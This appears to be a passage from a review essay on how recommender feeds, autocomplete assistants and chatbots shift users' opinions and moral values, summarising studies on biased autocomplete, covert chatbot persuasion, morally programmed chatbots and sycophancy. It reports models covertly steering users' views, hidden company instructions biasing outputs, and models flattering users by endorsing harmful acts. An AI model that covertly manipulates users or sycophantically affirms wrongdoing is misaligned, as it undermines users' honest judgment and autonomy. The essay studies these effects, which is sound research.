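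A longer experiment did not find a larger effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives promoted constructive posts or added reliable news, for example. Taken together, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees and reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations. They had no significant effect on empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. The interventions differ too much from Piccardi's for a strict comparison, but these results show no sign that small effects grow into large ones over half a year.

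### Attitudes, identity and values

None of these results shows a change in values. Views of Zelensky and the Trump investigations are attitudes, as is warmth towards a party. Policy priorities come closest to values, but a person who moves crime up the list may have come to care more about security, or may just have seen more posts about crime and concluded it was getting worse. Only a change in values would also show up in judgments unrelated to crime. Piccardi and colleagues asked about personal values in their first survey, drawing partly on Schwartz's work, but not in their final survey, so they couldn't check whether those values had changed.

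Partisanship is an identity, not a value, and people can belong to the same party for different reasons. Its stability suggests that seven weeks of the algorithm did not change people's deeper political commitments, but it doesn't rule out a change in how they applied them. Someone who had always valued national independence could remain a Republican and come to see that value as a reason not to send aid to Ukraine. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a statement from Hodler's university, the University of St. Gallen, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. That may be true, but a seven-week experiment is too short to distinguish a slow change from no change.

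A lasting change in behaviour is also weak evidence of a change in the person. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to get people to bed by showing them clips of celebrities urging them to rest. Late-night use rose by almost 15%, and overall use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers suggest that some users had always liked celebrity videos, and that the recommender learned this from their reactions and began to serve more of them. On this account, the users' tastes did not change. Theorists have modelled systems that change the preferences they learn from, but viewing figures alone cannot show whether a system has changed users' preferences or learned ones they already had.

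### Selecting posts and giving answers

A feed selects from what other people have written, whereas an assistant also argues, drafts and answers questions. Suppose the bookkeeper's feed filled up with posts about neglected parents. She might come to see her father's situation as more urgent, but she would still have to work out what to do about it. An assistant can work that out for her and write the message telling her brother what she has decided. She also turns to the assistant because her values conflict, and people seldom open X for that reason.

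In other ways, an assistant leaves a user more room to resist than a feed does, because she can dispute its reasons. A feed gives no reasons for its ranking, and 74% of the participants in Piccardi's experiment reported that the extension had made no difference to their experience of X. Some differences between feeds and assistants make an assistant's influence stronger and others make it weaker, so the size of the effects on X is a poor guide to the size of an assistant's.

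The asymmetry between switching the recommender on and switching it off is more useful, because it shows how a test of assistants could mislead. An experiment that took an assistant away from regular users for a few weeks might find no change in their attitudes or values, even if the assistant had influenced them when they first started using it. Researchers would also need to give assistants to people who had never used one, and such people are becoming harder to find.

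## Writing with a biased assistant: the autocomplete experiments

Unlike X's algorithm, a writing assistant can supply the words of a user's own post. Email programs and word processors now offer to finish people's sentences, and people who accept a suggestion present it as their own view. A research group centred at Cornell University has tested whether they then come to hold that view.

### A post about social media

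For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to join a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote their posts alone. The rest had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Whenever they paused, it suggested a continuation in grey, which they could accept word by word with the tab key. They did not know that the software added an instruction to each request. For one group, the instruction was to explain why social media is good for society, and for the other, why it is bad.

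The assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence would argue for its side. Convenience explains part of this, since the people who finished fastest followed the assistant most. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without the assistant's help and took only 11.5% entirely from its suggestions, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task leaned towards its side.

Afterwards, everyone answered a survey without an assistant. Of those who had written alone, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The favourable assistant shifted answers by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction. Seven weeks of X's algorithm had moved opinion by 0.12 standard deviations. However, that was measured on an index of many issues, while this survey asked about the subject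 people had just written about.

Jakesch and colleagues tested one topic in one sitting and did not record people's opinions beforehand. They asked people at the end what they had thought at the start, but these recollections differed slightly depending on which assistant people had used. The design also could not separate the effect of writing with the assistant from the effect of reading its arguments.

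### Five more topics, a list of arguments and a warning

Two later preregistered experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, filled most of these gaps. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) report them in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, and Dolan (2026) describes the details in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

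In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments and then wrote without help. The final survey mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics to disguise its purpose. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had used the assistant were almost half a point more favourable to testing than people who had written alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

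In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. Each participant wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position among participants who wrote with it, but not among those who wrote alone.

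According to Science News, roughly three-quarters of participants with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. The researchers therefore expected a warning to help. In the second experiment, they told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*).

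Warnings have a mixed record with chatbots too. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them weakened its effect on all 60 British policy issues tested, though a simpler label did little. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that argued against conspiracy theories was about as effective whether or not people knew it would try to persuade them. Perhaps a warning helps most when people can expect an argument and prepare for it. An autocomplete suggestion appears mid-sentence, while the writer is thinking about what to say next. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the autocomplete study, wonders whether a warning would have to appear beside each suggestion to work.

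### Do people come to believe what they have written?

The researchers suspected that the assistant changes what people write, and that writing it then changes what they think. Psychologists have several explanations for the second step. According to self-perception theory, people without a firm opinion infer one from their own behaviour, so a woman who has just written three sentences defending standardized tests concludes that she must approve of them. According to cognitive dissonance theory, she is uncomfortable that what she wrote differs from what she believes, so she changes the belief to match. A third explanation, biased scanning, is that the arguments she wrote come to mind more easily when she reaches the survey.

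The assistant had a stronger effect than the list of its arguments, which is the best evidence that writing matters. Jakesch and colleagues had also found that participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. If its arguments had been persuading participants, their posts should have leaned further as they wrote.

The comparison with the list doesn't isolate the effect of writing. People read the list once, before they started, whereas the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote and continued their own last words, so they may have paid more attention to the suggestions. About 30% of the people with an assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its words, yet their attitudes shifted as well. They may have steered their own sentences towards the suggestions, or reading the suggestions may have been enough. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found that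 people who thought an issue through in conversation with an AI were not much more persuaded than people who read one generic message, so active involvement doesn't always add much. A better test would show everyone the same suggestions while they wrote, but ask half of them to argue the opposite. If writing is what changes minds, that half should move away from the assistant's position.

That the debriefing failed counts somewhat against self-perception as an explanation. Someone who infers her opinion from her essay should trust that inference less once she learns that a biased program prompted parts of the essay. Biased scanning fits better, because arguments that have become easy to recall remain so after a debriefing. But most participants did not think the assistant had affected them, so they may have seen nothing to correct.

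The debriefing also comes close to a test that Colburn's account of covert influence suggests, telling people how they were influenced and seeing what they still believe. The participants kept their shifted opinions, which might suggest that the influence did not depend on staying hidden. However, they learned only that the suggestions were biased, not that their own opinions had moved. Showing each person their earlier answer, which the researchers had on file, would have been a better test.

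### Assistants that nobody set out to bias

Jakesch and colleagues found that one hidden instruction was not enough to keep their assistant biased. Its suggestions began to support the views of participants who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a reminder before the last sentence each person had written. An unmodified assistant would presumably have supported these writers' views more often. The autocomplete experiments therefore measure what a company or a political campaign could do with such a tool, and they probably overstate the effect of an ordinary assistant on a writer with firm views.

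Ordinary assistants still change how a writer's opinions come across. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political proposals. Each person rated a proposal, listed reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were small. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own, and about half of those who did said it expressed their opinion better.

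Readers who did not know how the paragraphs had been produced rated writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on scales from 0 to 100, based on the AI's paragraphs than on the writers' own. The distortion shrank but did not disappear when the AI had the writer's full paragraph to work from. Most writers said they would not want to appear more extreme, but warning them that AI tends to have this effect did not change how often they edited or which version they preferred.

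Röttger and colleagues then had the AI write several drafts and used trained models to choose the one likely to stay closest to the writer's position. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers also preferred the AI's version less often, in 49% of cases instead of 59%. Writers liked to sound clear and confident, and readers tended to see confident writers as more extreme, so the drafts that made writers seem less extreme also appealed to them less.

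The study measured how writers appeared to others, not whether their own views became more extreme. If people come to believe what they put their names to, some writers may have moved towards the stronger views in their texts. The AI may also have helped them better express opinions they already held. *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language* describes a smaller trial with 50 people, in which those who used a language model said that their essays were less creative and not in their own voice. Such essays could still have stated the writers' opinions accurately.

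Small changes to individual posts matter more if they all go in the same direction. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics and told the models to draft or improve a post while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). One of Google's models moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic in the main analysis, including feminism and climate change, except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". The other models mostly showed similar biases. Some edits reversed a post's meaning. Christian Daily International's *AI editing tools could shift public opinion by quietly rewriting users' words* reports that a model from the Chinese company Alibaba turned a post denying that Jesus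 was real into one affirming it. The study's main analysis excluded reversals because a user would probably notice them, so its results come from subtler edits.

No people took part in this experiment. To estimate what the edits might do to public opinion, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model in which people repeatedly update their opinions. Each new opinion is a weighted average of the person's original opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions that others appear to hold after the AI has edited their posts, with weight 1 − λ. In a simple version, everyone is equally stubborn, influence is evenly balanced across the network, and the AI moves every opinion a fraction 1 − m of the way towards a fixed position. The average opinion then eventually shifts by the AI's one-off bias multiplied by

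(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

If λ is 0.3 and the AI moves each opinion a tenth of the way (m = 0.9), the eventual shift is about 1.9 times the original bias. In simulations on a real Twitter network in which 60% of users had AI edit their posts, the shift was as much as 8.9 times the original bias. These figures depend on strong assumptions, including that AI edits every post those users write on the topic and that readers take the edited posts at face value.

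A company can also bias a widely used tool with a single instruction. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced a feature on X that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The researchers traced this to a guideline to challenge "mainstream narratives", and found no significant bias when they removed it. The hidden instruction in the autocomplete experiments was therefore similar to instructions that companies use, though X's guideline did not mention abortion.

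### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in the autocomplete experiments had to write about the topic on which the assistant was biased. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, but then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

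Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world.

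The most likely reason this result differs from the autocomplete experiments is that the covert chatbot had fewer chances to influence people. Most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot often, whereas the autocomplete assistant offered biased suggestions at every pause. The covert chatbot also always argued against what the user already thought, while the autocomplete assistants favored the same side for everyone in a group and so often encouraged people who half agreed. Finally, users of the covert chatbot read its arguments without writing them into a statement of their own, which would matter if people come to believe what they write. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving people a biased autocomplete tool for eight weeks of ordinary writing.

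Such an experiment could also show whether the effect lasts. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured attitudes only shortly after the writing task, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was probably temporary. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of open persuasion by AI fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation to 1.9 points months later. If the effect of autocomplete faded at the same rate, a shift of half a point on the five-point scale would shrink to less than a tenth of a point. Repeated use might renew it, but the eight-week experiment gives little reason to expect the effects of small amounts of covert argument to add up.

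All of these experiments measured attitudes to public issues, on which many people have no settled view and little personal stake. The bookkeeper knows her own situation far better than most people know fracking, which may make her harder to sway. But she keeps bringing up her father, so an assistant with a consistent bias about family duty would get many chances to influence her. If it also drafts the message to her brother, she may end up defending reasons she first read on the screen. Naaman told Science News that he guards against this by writing down his own thoughts before asking AI for help.

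## Asking a chatbot what is right: experiments on moral advice

People in the autocomplete experiments hadn't asked the assistant for its opinion, but people who ask a chatbot what they ought to do want one. If its answers always follow the same moral principle, they may start to apply that principle themselves. This would be closer to a change in values than a new opinion about fracking is. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change using two chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They programmed one to follow deontology, the view that some acts are wrong however much good they do, and the other to follow utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever does the most good overall.

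### Two scores from twenty dilemmas

Participants judged whether a harmful act was appropriate in each of 20 dilemmas. A single answer is hard to interpret, because someone who won't sacrifice one person to save five may have a firm rule against killing, or may just care little about the five. To separate these explanations, Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation, a method that compares answers to two kinds of dilemma. For example, a deontologist and a utilitarian will disagree about torturing a prisoner to find a bomb that would kill hundreds of people, but both will reject the torture if the bomb would only splash some paint. Deontology and utilitarianism conflicted in ten of the dilemmas and agreed in the other ten.

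The method assumes that a person judges by consequences with probability U. When she doesn't, she follows a rule against harm with probability D, and when she does neither, she accepts the harm. The probability that she rejects a harm is therefore U + (1 − U)D if the harm does no good, and (1 − U)D if it does enough good to outweigh the harm.

Suppose she rejects harm in 90% of the cases where it does no good and 60% of the cases where it does. Her utilitarian score is the difference, U = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Her deontological score is D = 0.6 / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.86. If she rejected both kinds of harm equally often, her utilitarian score would be zero, because the consequences would make no difference to her answers. D is undefined for anyone who gives the utilitarian answer every time, since it becomes zero divided by zero, and the researchers excluded the five people who did so.

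### A shift that lasted two weeks

In the first experiment, 124 people answered all 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the chatbots. Participants discussed every dilemma with their chatbot, in about two and a half exchanges on average, and then gave their own judgment. Two weeks after that, they answered the same dilemmas alone again. The table gives the average scores, rescaled so that 0 is roughly the average over the whole experiment.

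| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological score, rule-based chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological score, utilitarian chatbot | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian score, rule-based chatbot | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian score, utilitarian chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score for its own principle and barely changed the other score. Right after the conversations, the gap between the groups was 0.98 standard deviations on the utilitarian score and 0.90 on the deontological (rule-based) score. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.73 and 0.53. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.98 means the average person who talked to the utilitarian chatbot was more utilitarian than about 84% of those who talked to the deontological one. After two weeks, that figure was still about 77%.

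These are large effects by the standards of persuasion research, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalized the chatbots' arguments. But participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may instead have remembered and repeated the answers they had reached with the chatbot's help. The researchers consider two weeks long enough to limit this. New dilemmas would have been a better safeguard, because people who had adopted a principle could apply it to cases they had never discussed.

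The first experiment also had no group that answered the dilemmas three times without a chatbot. Both groups answered the dilemmas equally often, so the difference between them must still come from the chatbots. But without such a group, it is hard to say how much each chatbot changed people's answers.

### From dilemmas to policies

The second experiment, with 274 Americans, did include a group without a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who used the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontology and 0.75 lower on utilitarianism. The utilitarian chatbot raised the utilitarian score by 0.67 and did not significantly change the deontological one.

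Participants then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, and rated each from 1 to 7. These included abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership and the torture of terrorists. The chatbots had not discussed policy with participants. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot, by making people more deontological, lowered agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The significant drops in agreement ranged from about 0.2 to 0.5 points, with the largest for abortion rights. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect.

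The pattern doesn't favour the left or the right. The researchers suggest that introducing a policy feels like an act for which its supporters share responsibility, while leaving things as they are does not. A person who has become more wary of doing harm may therefore prefer to leave things alone. People who judge a policy by its consequences can still disagree about what those would be.

The policy results are weaker evidence than the shifts in the scores. They are indirect effects, which are statistical estimates of how much of a difference between groups is due to the deontological score. These estimates rest on the assumption that the score influences people's views on policy, which the random assignment of chatbots does not establish. An indirect effect can also occur when two groups support a policy about equally, because other influences may cancel it out.

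A change in values should last and also apply to cases people haven't discussed. The first experiment found a shift that lasted, and the second found signs of a shift that extended to other cases, but neither experiment tested for both.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 53 participants rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot that tried to change their judgments and four with a neutral one. Only the judgments discussed with the persuasive chatbot changed, by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and two weeks later the effect had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1. Participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them and found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing.

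Persuasion usually fades, so it would be surprising if such effects generally grew. With 53 participants, the sizes of the effects are also uncertain. The participants' views on punishment did not change. People who had adopted a stricter standard might be expected to think that offenders deserved more punishment, so the participants may have changed how they judged particular acts rather than their standards.

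### Do the reasons matter?

Under several of the accounts of autonomy described earlier, there would be little wrong with these shifts if people had weighed the chatbots' reasons and accepted them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether the reasons made any difference. They gave 1,269 people the footbridge dilemma, which asks whether to push a man off a bridge to his death to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. They also gave participants advice, with or without an argument, and attributed it to either ChatGPT or a moral advisor. People followed the advice just as readily without an argument, whichever source it was attributed to.

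Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. Human advice would do this too, but advice is much easier to get from a chatbot. In earlier work, from 2023, the team also found that people underestimated how much ChatGPT's advice influenced them.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used more ordinary problems than whether to push a man off a bridge. In one, someone promises to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some of their 189 participants that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Participants considered the philosopher more trustworthy than ChatGPT, but the advice influenced them equally whichever source they were told it had.

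In a second experiment, 490 people first tried out an assistant called AdviceAI, which gave half of them useful advice and the other half absurd advice. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance. People who had seen the absurd version thought much less of AdviceAI, but its later advice about a dilemma like the laptop sale swayed them as much as it swayed the others.

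In a third experiment, with 663 people, AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option but gave different reasons for it. Some people got sensible reasons, some got only a restatement of the facts, and the rest got absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200. Sensible reasons were no more persuasive than a restatement of the facts, and in both groups answers moved about 8 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale. Absurd reasons moved answers 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, defer to it.

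This may underestimate the participants. The advice without reasons still reminded them that the laptop would fetch $300, and the appeal of an extra $100 is obvious. A bare recommendation might make people think of the reasons for themselves. The experiment shows that AdviceAI's reasons added nothing, but it doesn't show that people had no reasons of their own.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons did matter. They adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiment on how people respond when everyone else in a group gives the same wrong answer. Participants in Russia judged 18 moral dilemmas after hearing other answers, most of which went against common moral norms. The answers came either from six people on a video call, who were working for the researchers, or from a robotic voice that participants believed was an AI. When the voice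 added a sentence or two of philosophical justification, it swayed people about as much as the six humans did. Without the justification, it had much less influence. Each group had only about 40 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the AI and the humans.

The "good enough" test may explain why these results differ from those of Landes and colleagues. Selling a laptop to the highest bidder is easy to defend, so people accept a recommendation to do so without an argument, but they need some explanation before they will take seriously an answer that offends common morality. Even so, the explanation may have helped mainly by making the AI seem competent. One participant who heard it thought the AI probably had all the moral norms "uploaded into him", while people who heard answers without an explanation described the AI as soulless or poorly trained.

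Participants also wrote their answers down privately. Among those who listened to the six humans, 56% of spoken answers differed markedly from the written ones, compared with under 3% among those who heard the AI give reasons. People apparently went along with the group to avoid standing out but sincerely agreed with the AI.

People seem easier to sway when they are unsure. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people in Japan to judge the footbridge dilemma and a milder version, in which pulling a switch diverts the trolley towards one person instead of five. They then showed each participant arguments from ChatGPT against the answer that participant had just given. Of the participants, 32% reversed their judgment in the switch version and 37% did so in the footbridge version. Reversals were more common among people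 who had found the decision difficult, which fits the idea that advice offers a way out of a dilemma. General trust in AI made no detectable difference.

Participants aged 65 to 83 shifted more than students did in the switch dilemma, and in the footbridge dilemma older people with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to reverse their judgment. Experience with chatbots could also explain the difference between the age groups, because 84% of the students had used a program like ChatGPT before, compared with 12% of the older group. The experiment had no group that answered twice without advice, and none that read counterarguments from a person. Some participants may have changed their answers because they thought again, or because an experimenter had just reminded them of their first answer and shown them a case against it.

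### Who asks chatbots for moral advice

Participants in these experiments received moral advice whether or not they would have asked for it. For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) instead asked 695 Americans, across two surveys, how often they sought moral advice from chatbots and from other sources. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, even though religious people already have scripture and clergy, and the Vatican has warned against substituting technology for God. The correlation was 0.31 in one survey and 0.33 in the other, which corresponds to about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked chatbots. It remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income and politics.

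The main explanation was that religious people sought moral advice more often in general, including from 13 sources unrelated to religion or AI. Some also regarded chatbots as trusted authorities on morality, although in the second survey this belief was not significantly linked to religious practice once the researchers adjusted for people's backgrounds. Neither a general respect for authority nor a tendency to see AI as humanlike explained anything further.

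These correlations are based on self-reports, and they show how often people ask a chatbot for advice rather than whether they follow it. But they don't suggest that chatbots are mainly replacing human advisers. The link between religious practice and asking a chatbot was stronger among people who had good access to other sources of moral advice. Someone who also asks a sister and a priest will soon notice when their answers conflict with the chatbot's and have to decide between them. If the bookkeeper asks only an assistant, she may never hear an objection to its answer.

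### What is lost by taking moral answers on trust

Philosophers were arguing about moral deference well before chatbots could give advice. Moral deference means believing that something is right or wrong because someone else says so. Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realizes that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many people find this odd, though they wouldn't find it odd if Eleanor took a physicist's word about physics.

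The dispute is about whether the bookkeeper should take an assistant's word for what she owes her father. She can reasonably rely on it for facts, such as what home care costs, provided it is accurate, and still decide that question for herself.

Hills thinks that people who defer to others on moral questions miss out on moral understanding. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, by her critic Paulina Sliwa, describes Hills as treating this understanding as a set of abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) compares having moral knowledge without understanding to knowing a physics formula without understanding why it contains one constant rather than another. Suppose Eleanor believes that eating meat is wrong because a friend told her so. If the friend is right, Eleanor knows that eating meat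 is wrong, but she may have no idea whether wearing leather is wrong too.

*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* explains that Hills and Sarah McGrath also argue that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. Eleanor may do the right thing when she gives up meat, but she doesn't do it for the reasons that make it right. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's view that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass", whereas someone who defers only has access to one. This would be true even of someone who deferred to a perfectly reliable assistant.

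Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, replies that people have a duty to minimize their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. Suppose the bookkeeper gets decisions like this one right seven times out of ten, and an adviser nine times out of ten. If she insists on her own judgment because she wants to understand, she triples her father's risk of being wronged. Enoch agrees that there is something "fishy" about moral deference, but considers it sometimes required and even admirable.

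The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Robert Howell points out that deferring could almost always be the right thing to do and still be worse than reaching the same knowledge without deferring. The bookkeeper might be right to follow good advice this week and still regret needing it. Her regret would matter more if she had to ask every week, because she would never gain the understanding that Hills describes.

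*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can gain moral understanding from others when the exchange is cooperative. A chatbot seems well suited to this, since the bookkeeper can keep asking it why until she can explain the answer to her brother. But Krügel and Landes found that a recommendation without reasons persuaded participants as well as one with reasons, which raises doubt about how many people would keep asking.

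Enoch's argument also depends on the adviser being more reliable than the person who defers. Current models can identify many of the considerations that bear on a moral decision. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to list the considerations that a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, and compared the lists with ones that philosophers had written. Three leading models captured 84 to 89% of what was on the philosophers' lists. In a further comparison, considerations that only the models listed outnumbered those that only the philosophers listed by more than two to one. But a complete list doesn't settle how to weigh the considerations, and assistants that tend to agree with their users may weigh them in the user's favour.

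The participants in these experiments did not seem to care much whether their adviser was reliable. They took advice from an AdviceAI even though it had just recommended interpretive dance. Lyu's two chatbots followed principles that conflict in half of the dilemmas, and people moved towards whichever chatbot's principle they were given. If those dilemmas have right answers, at least some of the participants moved away from them. Enoch's defence would cover a person who had good reason to think her adviser judged better than she did, but these participants had been given hardly any reason to think so.

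How a person asks may also matter. When the same three models wrote an ordinary analysis of a dilemma instead of a list, they covered only 68 to 72% of the philosophers' considerations. The bookkeeper would probably learn more by asking an assistant what to consider than by asking it what to do.

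## Assistants that take the user's side: experiments on sycophancy

The chatbots in Lyu's experiments moved people towards a principle that researchers had chosen. An assistant can also affect people's values by agreeing with judgments they already hold. Suppose the bookkeeper hires a carer for her father without asking her brother, who is furious. She describes the quarrel to an assistant and asks whether she did anything wrong. If it replies that she was only looking after her father, she doesn't find out whether her brother has a point or test her idea of what she owes her family.

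Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Earlier studies mostly tested whether models would go along with false statements, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with what the user wrote, for example by responding to "I think I did something wrong" by saying that the user did what was right for them.

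### How often models endorse what users do

Cheng and colleagues gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. About 3,000 prompts were general requests for advice, for which the researchers also had human answers. Another 2,000 came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether they were at fault. The researchers picked posts where users had judged the writer to be at fault. The remaining 6,560 prompts mentioned potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. A language model judged whether each answer explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

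People endorsed the user's action in 39% of answers to the requests for advice, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models also sided with 51% of the Reddit posters whom the forum had blamed, and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than people did, appears to be the average of these three results, which would make it a gap of 49 percentage points rather than a 49% relative increase. The Decoder describes a Reddit case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human comment explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

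The figures for advice and harmful acts leave out answers that took no clear side. A typical model took a clear side in only 1,432 of its 6,560 answers about harmful acts, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of all the acts. The human baseline is also questionable. In a letter to *Science*, quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University points out that highly rated online comments may be a poor guide to how people talk in real life, where they flatter too.

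### Imagined and real quarrels

In two experiments, people imagined having written one of four Reddit posts. Forum users had blamed the poster in each case, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the forum users. In a third experiment, people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologizing. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was among people who received the sycophantic replies.

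| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

In people's own conflicts, sycophantic replies raised their conviction of being right by 25% and lowered their willingness to make amends by 10%. Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. The effects were much the same whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and whether participants believed it came from an AI or a person.

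Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They often described it as "objective" or "fair". In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about their own conflicts, and some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered their trust in the chatbot but had no reliable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Warnings about biased autocomplete had failed in a similar way.

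### Compared with what?

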